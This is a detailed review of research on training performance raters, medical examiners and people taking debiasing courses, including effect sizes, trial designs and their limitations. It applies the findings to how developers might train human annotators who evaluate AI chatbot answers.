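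Trainees who received both error training and accuracy training did significantly worse on the correlation measure than those who received accuracy training alone. Pulakos suggests that the trainer may have packed too much into 90 minutes, or that trainees may have watched their own scores when they should have been watching the managers. Several students told her that they had deliberately spread their scores to "avoid the errors", although they would have preferred to give more uniform ones. These remarks support the second explanation, but Pulakos acknowledges that her design can't show which is correct.

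Accuracy training improved scores on only three of the five qualities: structuring the interview, resolving conflict and developing the subordinate. It made little difference to scores for building rapport and motivating the subordinate. Pulakos suspects that the form described those two less concretely. Setting dates for progress meetings is easier to recognise than warmth. An AI developer might similarly find it easier to teach raters to spot an unsupported claim than to agree on a "helpful tone".

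Only the accuracy trainees and those who took the combined course received feedback on whether their practice scores were right. Some of the accuracy trainees' gain may have come from this feedback rather than from the lecture. In McCusker and Hauenstein's later experiment, feedback raised accuracy but the training content did not.

### Training for the judgement that raters will make

A second experiment, reported in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* (Pulakos, 1984), tested whether the same course would help with any rating form. In it, 144 students scored the same kind of videos. Half used a form to judge how well each manager performed. The others used one to count how often the manager did particular things, such as offering useful advice.

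She trained some students to evaluate performance, taught others to memorise the listed behaviours and count them, and gave the rest a role-play exercise of the same length. Distances on the two forms are not comparable with each other because the scales differ:

| Average distance from experts | Trained to evaluate | Trained to count | Role-play only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form for evaluating performance | 0.89 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
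| Form for counting behaviours | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

Learning to count helped the students evaluate a little better, presumably because they remembered more of what they had seen, but learning to evaluate didn't help them count. Pulakos suggests that once raters decide a manager is good, they tend to remember what a good manager would have done.

By the same reasoning, a course in choosing the better of two chatbot answers may not help an annotator count factual errors. A developer who collects both kinds of judgement should test each separately.

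### Two reviews of the evidence

In 1994 David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt combined the results of earlier experiments in *Rater training for performance appraisal*. They distinguished four types of training and four outcomes: halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observational accuracy, which is how well raters notice and remember what happened. The effect sizes below are theirs, as reported by Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019) in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*

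| Type of training | What raters learn | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rater error training | To recognise and avoid halo, leniency and similar errors | Reduces errors, but can lower accuracy, depending on the focus of the course |
| Performance dimension training | What each quality on the form means | Brings raters into closer agreement, though researchers have rarely tested its effect on accuracy separately |
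| Behavioural observation training | To notice, record and remember behaviour | Rating accuracy *d* = 0.77; observational accuracy *d* = 0.49 |
| Frame-of-reference training | To apply a shared standard to examples | Rating accuracy *d* = 0.83 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between the averages of the trained and untrained groups, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If both groups' scores form bell curves of equal width, a *d* of 0.83 means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters. The *d* for observation training is almost as high, but Rosales Sánchez and colleagues note that few researchers have studied this training.

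Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) updated the review in *Rater training revisited*, which covered more than four times as many studies. They still found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy, but with an effect size of only 0.50, which means the average trained rater was more accurate than about 69% of untrained ones.

The estimate may have shrunk partly because researchers measured accuracy in different ways. Roch and colleagues found that training improved some measures more than others, with one of the largest gains on a measure that Borman introduced. Borman's measure is a correlation, so a rater who scores everyone exactly two points too high still gets a perfect score. If training raised accuracy by 0.8 on one measure and 0.2 on another, a review that drew equally on both would report 0.5, while one that drew mostly on the first would report an effect closer to 0.8.

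Estimates from small experiments also vary widely by chance. If the true effect were 0.50 and each group had 24 people, as in Pulakos's second experiment, about 15% of such experiments would produce an estimate of 0.80 or more. An estimate would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so if journals published only significant results, every published estimate from these experiments would be too high. Nobody has shown that chance and selective publication explain the fall from 0.83 to 0.50, but they are reasons to trust the larger review more and to treat even 0.50 with some caution.

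Stamoulis points out that some early experiments gave practice and feedback only to the frame-of-reference group. In one, the frame-of-reference session lasted 30 minutes and the error session only 15. Combining the results of many such experiments does not correct for these differences in training.

### Knowing about biases without rating better

Rosales Sánchez and colleagues asked 85 psychology students to score an office worker on video, and analysed the results of 82. One group took frame-of-reference training together with lessons on the qualities to be scored, one took observation training, one took error training, one took a course combining all of these, and a fifth group had no training. Each student took the tests before the training, a few days later and after a month. Three experts agreed on the reference scores.

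The error-training group learned its lesson well. Its average on a quiz about rating biases rose from 2.7 out of 10 to 7.7, and was still 7.4 a month later. But these students' scores for the worker's main tasks were no closer to the experts' than before:

| Average distance from experts on main tasks (students) | Before | After | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
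| Error training | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Frame-of-reference training | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| All types combined | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A developer who tests annotators with a quiz on bias could therefore conclude that a course had worked even though the annotators' judgements hadn't changed. Observation training was no more successful, since all five groups, including the untrained one, got better at remembering events in a short film as they repeated the test.

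Rosales Sánchez and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 42 employees (average age 43) who supervised or assessed others at work. Among those who took the combined course, the average distance from the experts' scores fell from 0.7 to 0.4, and to 0.2 after a month. In the untrained group, it fell from 1.1 to 0.9 and stayed there. The combined course also made scores for "citizenship", such as helping colleagues, more accurate, which no course had done among the students.

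Error training did no harm as part of this combined course, unlike in Pulakos's experiment. The courses lasted 2 to 13 hours, and the combined course was presumably the longest, so its trainees may have had time to absorb everything. That would fit Pulakos's first explanation, that her version packed too much into 90 minutes.

Both experiments have serious weaknesses. People joined groups according to their availability rather than at random, and each group had fewer than 20 members. The untrained groups took no alternative course, so extra time and attention may explain part of the gains. Everyone also scored the same worker three times, in two versions of one video. Trained raters came closer to the experts on this worker, but neither experiment tested them on others.

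### How much of a score depends on the work?

Another way to judge training is to measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the work and how much from the rater. In 2024 a team of organisational psychologists did this by pooling four experiments with 471 students at three American universities. Of these, 302 took 45 minutes of frame-of-reference training. The rest spent the same time hearing definitions of the qualities to be rated and watching a general video about appraisal. Everyone then scored two executives, one strong and one weak.

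| Source of variation in scores | Trained raters | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| The difference between the strong and weak executives | 54.6% | 33.5% |
| Raters disagreeing about how far apart the two executives were | 13.0% | 22.8% |
| Unexplained variation | 25.9% | 39.3% |
| The university where the session took place | 0.3% | 1.4% |

The remaining few per cent came from other sources, such as differences between the qualities. The figures show that trained raters' scores depended more on which executive they were watching and less on who was doing the rating. They don't measure how much of the variation training caused. The location made almost no difference, so the course did not seem to need one gifted trainer.

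Most of the improvement was in ratings of the weak executive. Trained and untrained raters gave the strong executive similar scores, but untrained raters scored the weak one too generously on most qualities. This fits Bernardin and Buckley's hope that a shared standard would curb inflated ratings without telling raters to be harsher. If the same is true of AI output, practice sets should contain many bad answers, including some that are bad in only one respect.

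With only two executives, though, the researchers could not separate performance from age, attractiveness or anything else that differed between them. The control group had no practice video. This kind of analysis also could not detect a mistake that all the trained raters shared.

### Students, scripted videos and immediate tests

In most of this research, students watched short videos of strangers and scored them straight away. A manager scores people they know, relying on patchy memories of the past year, and may have reasons to be generous, such as keeping the peace or protecting someone's pay. Training managers to recognize a 3 will not help when they already know an employee deserves a 3 but choose to give a 5.

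Pulakos replied that students in earlier research had made hiring decisions much like those of professional interviewers. But she expected experienced managers to have firmer ideas about good work, and thought a trainer might first have to convince them that their own standards were inadequate.

Some of the evidence comes from working people rather than students. The managers trained by Latham and colleagues still made fewer errors after six months, though that doesn't show their ratings were more accurate. Hedge and Kavanagh's university supervisors became slightly more accurate after two days of training in observation and shared standards, and less accurate after error training. The 42 employees in the 2019 experiment kept their gains for a month. These results agree with the student experiments, but Latham's managers and the 42 employees still judged people on video.

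Two analyses of workplace ratings that managers received from several kinds of colleague attributed 58% and 72% of the variation to the individual rater's habits. Frame-of-reference training may reduce that share, but an accuracy gain of half a standard deviation in the laboratory does not guarantee the same gain in annual reviews, where there are no reference scores to check ratings against.

The objection is weaker for annotators. They usually rate a short text while it is still on the screen, and have no relationship with its author. Pulakos made a similar point in 1984 about job interviews and assessment exercises, where raters also give scores soon after seeing a performance. In these respects, a student rating a ten-minute video is more like an annotator than like a manager. However, annotators may work for months, and a test on the day of the course cannot show whether they will keep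 applying the standard they learned.

Frame-of-reference training also requires known correct scores, so it suits questions about company policy or checkable facts better than questions of taste or proofs that even experts can't judge.

### A course on "avoiding length bias"

Teaching AI raters to "avoid length bias" is rater error training. Raters learn that choosing long answers too often is a suspicious pattern and that they should change it. The workplace evidence suggests that they will choose long answers less often, but gives little reason to expect their choices to be more accurate.

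For instance, a rater might compare 100 pairs of answers in which the longer one is better in 60, because it contains something the user needed. Before the course, the rater picks the longer answer in 55 of those 60 pairs and in 20 of the other 40. That makes 75 choices of the longer answer and, by coincidence, 75 correct choices. The course makes the rater uneasy about length, so the rater switches one in five of the "longer" choices to the shorter answer, regardless of which is better. The rater now picks the longer answer 60 times, which matches the number of pairs in which it is better, but makes only 68 correct choices. A developer who tracked only how often the longer answer won would conclude that the course had fully succeeded and miss the drop in accuracy.

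Before paying for a course to correct a bias, the developer should check that its raters have it. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models favoured a group of features that included length, but people on the whole did not. If the raters judge length correctly and the reward model overweights it, training the raters to distrust long answers would add new errors to the data.

If raters do favour padding, a frame-of-reference course could teach them to recognise it. The trainer would explain when extra length helps, such as when it covers a necessary exception, and when it doesn't, such as when it repeats the question. Raters would then practise on four kinds of pair: a complete long answer against an incomplete short one, a padded long answer against a complete short one, two good answers of different lengths, and two bad ones. For each pair, they would choose an answer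 and give a reason, then learn the reference choice and why the extra sentences did or did not help. They should practise on the same form they will use at work.

The trainer could still mention length bias, but Pulakos's combined course suggests that it shouldn't take up much of a short session. As in a test of confident tone, the test must include some pairs in which the answer raters have learned to distrust, here the longer one, is better.

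## What have trials of training for medical examiners found?

Medical examiners do much the same job as AI evaluators. They watch someone carry out a complicated task and judge whether it meets a written standard. They usually do this in structured clinical examinations, where they score students on a set task lasting a few minutes, such as examining a patient's chest. Because the examiners are already experts, trials that include an untrained group can show what a training course adds to professional knowledge.

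Training medical examiners often has little measurable benefit. Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, found 14 studies of training for senior doctors who assess trainees, of which four reported a benefit and ten found none. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, reviewed 20 studies from medicine, dentistry, nursing and other health professions, and also found inconsistent effects. Most of the courses they reviewed used frame-of-reference training, in which raters practise applying a shared standard. The two reviews overlap, and neither pooled its results because the courses and outcomes differed too much.

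### Four trials with surgeons

Surgeons have judged trainees' technical skill in several trials. Vergis and colleagues describe two, by Rogers and others (2002) and George and others (2013). Maniar ran another. *Impact of Rater Training on Residents Technical Skill Assessments* (2022) covers two operations, joining blood vessels and joining sections of bowel.

| Trial | Raters | Training | Comparison | Result |
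|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers and others | 8 surgeons | Video on rating errors | No training | Consistency between raters: 0.71 trained, 0.80 untrained |
| Maniar | 47 surgeons | Seven-minute frame-of-reference video | No training | Agreement on an overall scale: 0.71 trained, 0.46 untrained (not significant) |
| George and others | 44 surgeons | Immersive frame-of-reference course | Shorter version of the course | Accuracy: 88% immersive, 80% shorter (not significant) |
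| 2022 trial | 16 surgeons | Video showing performances at different levels | No training | Kappa with consensus scores: 0.65 trained, 0.57 untrained for blood vessels; no benefit for bowel |

Rogers and others measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which cannot exceed 1. Their surgeons judged a simple two-handed knot, and even the untrained ones were consistent, so training had little room to improve consistency. The trained surgeons did write more specific comments. Such comments could help a developer repair a system, even if the scores stay the same.

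Maniar tested agreement immediately and again after two weeks, and found no significant effect of training either time. In the first test, trained surgeons agreed more than untrained ones on all three main scoring forms, but the margins of error were wide. Vergis and colleagues count two papers on these 47 surgeons separately, so their ten null results come from fewer than ten groups of raters.

George and others compared a longer course with a shorter one and had no untrained group. A significant difference would have shown only that the longer course worked better, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that either course failed. Vergis and colleagues also mention ten surgeons in a "non-training group", which contradicts their description of two trained groups.

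In the 2022 trial, trained surgeons used more of the scale than untrained surgeons. The variance of their scores was 1.88 versus 1.14 for blood vessels and 1.44 versus 0.96 for bowel. The researchers interpreted this as a better ability to tell performances apart. But Cronbach's analysis showed that a wider spread is useful only if the better performances get the higher scores. In the trial, agreement with the consensus scores barely changed. The researchers concluded that high-stakes examinations should probably rely on consensus ratings instead of individual ones.

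### Stricter examiners who were no more accurate

*Effects of a rater training on rating accuracy*, by Weitz, Vinzentius and colleagues, describes a German trial from 2014 that used a real examination instead of prepared videos. Third-year medical students had ten minutes to examine a healthy volunteer from head to toe, and the examiner then told them their grade face to face. Twenty-one physicians graded 242 students. The researchers randomly assigned 11 of the physicians to a 90-minute workshop a few days beforehand.

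At the workshop, the physicians scored four videos of students at different levels and read out their scores on seven dimensions. Those with the most unusual scores had to justify them. After the discussion, the moderator pointed out the faults in each video.

Three observers later graded recordings of 218 examinations without knowing which examiners had attended the workshop. The median of their three grades served as the reference label. Trained examiners' grades were no closer to it than untrained examiners' (*P* = 0.64), but they were stricter (*P* = 0.01). Their median grade was 2, or "good" on the German scale, while the untrained examiners' was 2+. The observers' median was also 2, so the trained group came closer to the observers' overall strictness but did not grade individual students more accurately. The invented rater in the first section likewise accepted fewer answers after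 a course but got no more verdicts right.

The match in strictness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the observers had taken the same workshop as the trained examiners. Two of the observers were fifth-year students who agreed closely with each other, so they largely determined the reference grade. The third, a member of the teaching staff, graded more strictly, and even the trained examiners were lenient by comparison. The shared workshop should also have made the trained examiners look more accurate, which makes the null result on accuracy more convincing. Still, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an improvement in accuracy about half as large as the change in strictness.

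Ten of the 11 trained examiners felt more confident in their judgement afterwards. The trained group was also more willing than the untrained group to accept that the halo effect might have influenced the grades they gave. If a developer asked evaluators whether a similar course had helped, they would probably say yes, whether or not their verdicts had improved.

Other courses also made examiners stricter. In one study reviewed by Thampy and colleagues, assessors who had taken a half-day course gave lower marks and fewer passes than those who had not. In another, examiners failed more students after a three-hour workshop. Neither study established whether the extra fails were deserved. In Tanzania, six raters who had trained for three days often gave average scores to performances that actors had meant to be excellent. The raters seem to have been too strict, but the study had no untrained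 group, so it can't show that the course caused this. However, *The effectiveness of examiner training in a simulation-based assessment* (Haw For Chin, 2013) compared trained and untrained examiners of heart examinations and found no significant difference in their average scores.

### Trials that found a benefit

The clearest positive result in the 2020 review by Vergis and colleagues comes from van der Vleuten and others. According to the review, physicians used a checklist to score videos of students questioning and examining patients, and those who had a one-hour training session were more accurate than those randomly assigned to no training. Two papers by Dudek and others reported that doctors wrote better reports on their trainees after taking a course at home, but better reports don't show that the scores were more accurate.

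The fourth positive result, from a 2004 trial by Holmboe and others, is harder to interpret. The trial randomly assigned physicians to a four-day workshop or no workshop and tested them eight months later. Vergis and colleagues rate it as the only high-quality study in their review and report a lasting improvement in agreement. Weitz and colleagues report that the trained physicians were stricter and that some of their ratings covered a narrower range. Both groups could distinguish the three levels of performance in the test videos before and after the workshop. The workshop apparently made the physicians agree more for at least eight months, but there is little sign that it made them more accurate.

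Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, did measure accuracy. They randomly assigned 36 physiotherapists to a training group or a control group. All had treated patients for five to 20 years but had never scored this kind of examination. Everyone watched videos of a student testing the strength of a patient's hip muscles and scored 15 items from 0 to 2. The training group then had two 90-minute online sessions of discussion and feedback. The control group received an explanation of the scoring rubric and studied it on their own.

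| Agreement with the correct scores (weighted kappa) | Before | After | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trained raters | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| All control raters | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Trained raters who started below 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Control raters who started below 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Trained raters who started at 0.6 or above | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Control raters who started at 0.6 or above | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

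The trained group scored higher on both later tests, but across all 36 raters the difference in improvement between the groups was not significant (*p* = 0.16). It was significant among the 25 who started below 0.6 (*p* = 0.02). Regression to the mean would raise the scores of raters who started low in both groups, so it doesn't easily explain why the trained ones improved more.

The result after a month is less reliable than the immediate one. The immediate test used three new videos, but two of the three videos in the final test were ones the trained group had watched again and discussed in their sessions. They may have remembered the right scores for those two videos instead of retaining a general standard.

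The largest trial, published by Yeates and others in 2026, included 171 examiners from 12 medical schools. According to Thampy and colleagues, the trained examiners spent 35 minutes on two videos of a consultation about asthma, one excellent and one borderline, with agreed scores, explanations and group discussion. They and a control group that had not attended the session then scored two further performances. Training did not improve accuracy overall, but it made scores for the borderline performance more accurate and reduced variation among examiners whose scores were unusually far from the rest.

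Thampy and colleagues suggest that training may help most near the pass mark, where examiners are least certain. AI evaluators who must decide whether a system is just safe enough to release would benefit from that kind of help. But accuracy on borderline performances was a secondary outcome, measured on a single scripted performance. The examiners had also just seen another borderline example, whereas the other test performance was "good", a level missing from their training. They may have improved on the borderline performance because they had practised on a similar one. Researchers could check this by training examiners on clear passes and fails, then testing them on borderline cases.

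Smaller studies offer weaker support. Nine dentistry raters agreed with each other more after a month of weekly training sessions, but they scored the same two videos before and after, and there was no untrained group. Thampy and colleagues say in one place that this study found an improvement and in another that it found no significant improvement. A 45-minute session in pharmacy narrowed but did not close the gap between examiners' scores and those given by actors playing patients. In Malaysia, trained examiners reportedly scored more consistently and gave students fewer hints, but the researchers published no figures.

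### Why did so many trials find no effect?

Many of the trials were too small to detect a modest benefit. Only two of the 14 studies in Vergis and colleagues' review had calculated how many raters they needed, and one of them fell short of its recruitment target. In the earlier example, a trial with 47 raters and 20 items each would detect a five-point gain in accuracy about one time in five. If training produced a gain of that size, 14 such trials would yield about three significant results, and the review found four. Without the two papers on written reports, two of 12 were significant, which is also close to the expected number. The ten null results are therefore compatible with a small real benefit, although selective publication could also have produced the few positive ones.

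Small samples can't explain every failure to find an effect, since the trial with 171 examiners found no overall effect either. But that trial used only two performances, so its result may not apply to others. The smaller trials also didn't all show signs of a benefit. In the study by Rogers and others, the untrained surgeons were more consistent than the trained ones. In a 2009 trial by Cook and others, which Weitz and colleagues also discuss, a workshop for physicians improved neither agreement nor accuracy.

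The evidence that longer courses work better is poor. In 1980 Newble and others gave some examiners no training, some 30 minutes and some two and a half hours. The groups' levels of agreement did not differ significantly when they scored the same videos two months later. With only 18 examiners and such a long gap, the trial could easily have missed an effect. Across studies, Thampy and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the length of a course and its results. The successful courses included one that lasted an hour and one that lasted four days. *Successful implementation of a rater training program for medical students*, a study of students who rated simulated emergencies, found that a few practice videos were enough. A seven-minute video may well be too short, but the German physicians had twice as long as the American students whose ratings of executives improved after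 45 minutes.

Those students had few opinions about executives, whereas a physician may have spent years forming a view of what good work looks like. Edwards and others interviewed 16 examiners who had compared their scores with an agreed benchmark. Some changed their standards, while others dismissed the benchmark, especially if they found the reasons for it unconvincing. The examiners also engaged less when they knew the agreed score before watching. A trainer of AI evaluators can therefore ask for their verdict before revealing the agreed one, then give reasons that an expert would accept.

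The physiotherapists had worked for nine years on average and many of them improved, so professional experience alone doesn't prevent people from learning. But all of them were new to this kind of examining. To separate the effects of clinical experience from those of examining experience, a trial would have to train both new and established examiners and compare their gains with those of untrained colleagues. Weitz and colleagues found that experienced examiners were no more accurate than others, but that doesn't show whether they learned less from the workshop.

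High agreement before training is a better-supported explanation, but it fits only some of the trials. Watari and colleagues found no benefit among the 11 raters who started at 0.6 or above. In *The Utility of Peers and Trained Raters* (2022), untrained surgical teachers reached a reliability of 0.85 on one task, while trained raters reached only 0.77. On another task, the untrained teachers reached only 0.38, which left plenty of room for improvement, but the trained raters reached just 0.40. The untrained surgeons in Maniar's trial also had room to improve, with agreement as low as 0.33 on a checklist.

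The physiotherapists' results suggest that a developer should test annotators first and train those who score badly. Stamoulis found no such advantage in training raters with unusual standards, but both findings can be true because an unusual standard is only one reason for inaccurate scores. Each subgroup had few physiotherapists, so a developer should check that this policy works for its own annotators before excluding anyone from training.

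A good rubric might also provide most of the benefit before training starts. Physiotherapists who only studied the rubric improved at first, from 0.51 to 0.60, but practice or easier videos could explain the gain, which had almost disappeared a month later. Weitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which a structured form made examiners' observations much more accurate but did not make their overall verdicts agree more. Examiners with a rubric may all remember to check whether a student listened to the lungs, yet still disagree about how much to lower the grade if the student didn't.

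In a study of students who examined their peers, Thampy and colleagues found that training improved accuracy in scoring a physical examination but not communication, where there are more ways to do well. Pulakos's students likewise learned to score concrete behaviour more easily than warmth. If rubrics made training unnecessary, training should help most where the rubric is vague, but these results point the other way.

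Participants in the German workshop practised scoring seven separate dimensions, but in the examination everyone gave a single overall grade, because the untrained examiners did not know the checklist. This mismatch could have limited the benefit of the training, since Pulakos had found that training for one kind of judgement may not carry over to another. But when the three observers gave a second overall grade after completing the checklist, it was almost the same as their first. The mismatch may therefore have mattered little, although people who have just given a grade may be reluctant to change it.

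In *Evaluation of a novel assessment form for observing medical residents*, Donato and colleagues (2008) gave two groups of medical teachers the same hour of training but different rating forms. One form had prompts, fewer scoring levels and descriptions of the behaviour required for each score. This design measures the effect of the form but not of the training. A developer could measure both with four groups of evaluators, using either the old rubric or a clearer one, each with and without a course.

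## Does a lesson on cognitive bias change judgement, and does the change last?

Debiasing courses teach people about flaws in their own thinking, whereas the courses for managers and medical examiners mostly taught a standard for judging other people's work. After a single lesson of an hour or less, people usually show less bias on tests of the biases it covered, and some of the improvement remains two or three months later. Researchers know much less about whether the lesson leads to better decisions outside the test. The best evidence of a gain in accuracy comes from forecasting tournaments, in which people trained in probability predicted world events better than untrained people. None of the participants in these experiments judged AI output, but many had to weigh evidence for and against a claim, as AI evaluators do.

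### What does a one-session course teach?

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, may be why people who research a chatbot's answer can become more confident in it even when it is wrong. Psychologists often test for this bias with a puzzle by Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The right choice is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4, but the 4 cannot break the rule, because a card with a consonant may also have an even number.

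In another puzzle, a baker uses margarine, honey and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients, and the cake turns out well. To find out whether the honey was responsible, people tend to keep the honey and change something else. The better test is to replace the honey with sugar and keep everything else the same. An AI evaluator makes a similar mistake when they test whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests by trying only the ones it is most likely to refuse.

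In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposed four components for debiasing training: telling people about a bias, explaining which way it pushes their judgement, giving feedback, and giving extended feedback with coaching. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested a computer game that combined all four and took about an hour to play. The player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions based on limited evidence, and some of these decisions invite confirmation bias. At the end of each of the three levels, experts define the biases and give real examples, such as intelligence analysts' mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The player then learns how biased their own decisions were and does practice problems with immediate feedback.

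### National risk analysts before and after training

Governments ask risk analysts to estimate how likely floods, wars and pandemics are and how much harm they would do. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (2025), Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues tested 71 of these analysts at a conference in 2022. They made up more than half of the people working on national risk assessment in one European country, which the researchers agreed not to name. The researchers also tested 118 master's students on risk-related courses. After exclusions, 56 analysts and 116 students had completed both questionnaires.

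Everyone solved card puzzles and cause-finding puzzles like the one about the cake. Some were about everyday matters and others about national risks such as terrorism or nuclear safety. Each person's score ran from 0 (no biased answers) to 1 (all answers biased). A second questionnaire measured the bias blind spot, the tendency to think oneself less biased than other people. The training took about 40 minutes. It began with a 15-minute scripted lecture on biases. After a break, the participants worked together on Carter Racing, a business exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. They then answered new versions of the questionnaires. Half the participants had the two versions in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty should not have affected the averages.

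| | *F* | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias: analysts compared with students | 25.9 | 0.133 |
| Confirmation bias: before compared with after training | 20.7 | 0.109 |
| Bias blind spot: analysts compared with students | below 1 | – |
| Bias blind spot: before compared with after training | 5.7 | 0.034 |

Partial eta squared (η²) is the share of variation that an effect explains after setting aside the other effects in the analysis. The first two values are similar but not directly comparable, because the first compares the gap between the groups with differences between people, while the second compares the improvement with differences in how much people improved. A rough conversion to a common scale suggests that the analysts' advantage over the students was about twice as large as the gain after training.

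**Expertise.** The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students on everyday questions as well as on questions about national risks. Heerma van Voss and colleagues had expected a difference only on the national-risk questions, and they conclude that experience and expertise may reduce bias more broadly than earlier work had suggested. But people can't be randomly assigned to careers, and the two groups differed in other ways. The analysts were on average 43 years old with 19 years of work experience, the students 23 with one year, and a government ministry had picked the analysts for the job. The gap remained after statistical adjustment for age, education and knowledge of biases, but adjustment works poorly when groups overlap this little. People who reason carefully may also be more likely to become risk analysts.

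The analysts and the students improved by about the same amount after the lesson, so the analysts' experience had not made it unnecessary. However, the experiment had no untrained control group. The students were there to compare levels of expertise, and they took the same course, so some of the improvement may have come from solving the same kinds of puzzle twice within a couple of hours. Heerma van Voss and colleagues also report that the people with the most bias at the start improved most, but regression to the mean would produce that pattern even if the lesson had no effect.

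Plenty of bias remained after the course, with average scores of at least 0.35 for the analysts and 0.45 for the students. Both groups still believed they were less biased than the average person, and this belief was unrelated to how biased their answers were. The analysts may have been right, since they were comparing themselves with people in general. Even so, a developer who asked evaluators whether they needed debiasing would learn little about which of them did.

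Heerma van Voss and colleagues describe such training as a cheap intervention with considerable benefits for national risk analysis. No one in their experiment estimated an actual risk, so they didn't test those benefits.

### A game, a video and a test two months later

Morewedge and colleagues retested people after a longer gap. In their first experiment, 243 people in Pittsburgh either played the game or watched a 30-minute video about the same three biases: confirmation bias, the bias blind spot, and the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. A second experiment, with 238 people, used a new game and a new video about three other biases: anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant first number), social projection (assuming that other people think and feel as you do), and representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it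 seems). The researchers assigned people to the game or the video at random. They tested them before the training, straight afterwards, and again online, after eight weeks in the first experiment and 12 weeks in the second. About a fifth did not complete the last test.

| Reduction in overall bias score | Straight after | Eight or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% (*d* = 1.68) | 35% (*d* = 1.11) |
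| First experiment, video | 19% (*d* = 0.69) | 20% (*d* = 0.66) |
| Second experiment, game | 32% (*d* = 1.74) | 24% (*d* = 1.16) |
| Second experiment, video | 26% (*d* = 1.75) | 19% (*d* = 1.07) |

These effect sizes are not comparable with the much smaller 0.50 that Roch and colleagues found for frame-of-reference training. Roch and colleagues compared trained people with untrained ones, whereas Morewedge and colleagues compared people with their own earlier scores and divided the average change by how much that change varied from person to person. Part of the change may have come from taking the test again.

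The effect on confirmation bias was smaller and faded faster. Over eight weeks, *d* fell from 1.09 to 0.58 among people who played the game and from 0.38 to 0.26 among those who watched the video. The anchoring results may be meaningless. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) point out in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* that answers to the anchoring questions were too inconsistent with one another to measure a single bias.

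Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group, but Rhodes and others had something close to one. According to Korteling and colleagues, this was a group who watched a video unrelated to bias. Their bias scores had also fallen when they were tested later, although by less than the scores of people who had played a game. So practice with the questions probably explains some of the improvement in such experiments, including the one with risk analysts, but not all of it.

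The game may have worked better than the video because it gave people practice and showed them their own mistakes, but it also lasted twice as long. Korteling and colleagues describe experiments by other researchers in which people played a different game for either 30 or 60 minutes. The longer session reduced confirmation bias further in one experiment but made no difference in another. In a related trial, *Drawing Participants Attention to Their Own Biases Reduces Formation of False Memories* (2025), 1,026 Americans saw true and false news stories about politics. Those who first had a short lesson on their own bias "remembered" fewer events that had never happened. The lesson helped people somewhat more if they caught themselves being biased during it, but it also helped those who did not.

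People's knowledge of biases again poorly predicted whether they avoided them. In the first experiment by Morewedge and colleagues, people who watched the video raised their average score on a test of recognising biases from 35 to 69 out of 100. Those who played the game reached 59, but their own answers became much less biased. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues found a similar gap between knowledge and practice among students who learned about rating errors.

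### Better reasoning, or familiar questions?

Someone can score well on Wason's puzzle by learning to turn over the card that could break the rule, without applying the idea to anything else. Morewedge and colleagues tested for this with a questionnaire covering six forms of confirmation bias, of which the game taught only three. Straight after the game, people had improved about as much on the untaught forms (*d* = 0.79) as on the taught ones (*d* = 0.78). After eight weeks, the figures were 0.65 and 0.24. If players had only memorised the solutions to particular puzzles, they should have improved mainly on the taught forms. But they were still answering a questionnaire about bias for the researchers who had just trained them, so they had good reason to look for trick questions.

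Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, removed that hint. Students at HEC Paris, a business school, signed up for a free session that the school said could improve their "managerial decision-making ability", and played the first of the two games. In a separate course with different teachers, they also had to solve a version of Carter Racing, which their course outline had not mentioned. Nobody told them that the two were connected. (The national risk analysts worked through the same case as part of their training, so for them it was a lesson and not a test.)

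In the case, the student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. Racing looks profitable if the engine is unlikely to fail. One graph shows the temperature on days when engines failed, and on its own it shows no clear pattern. Another graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the temperature on days when they did not fail. The student has to compare the two to see that the engine is almost certain to fail in that morning's cold. A student who already wants to race may stop after the first graph.

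Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, but it could plausibly be as small as about 2 or as large as about 24. Sellier and colleagues describe trained students as 29% less likely to choose racing, the worse option, but these percentages give a relative reduction of 19%.

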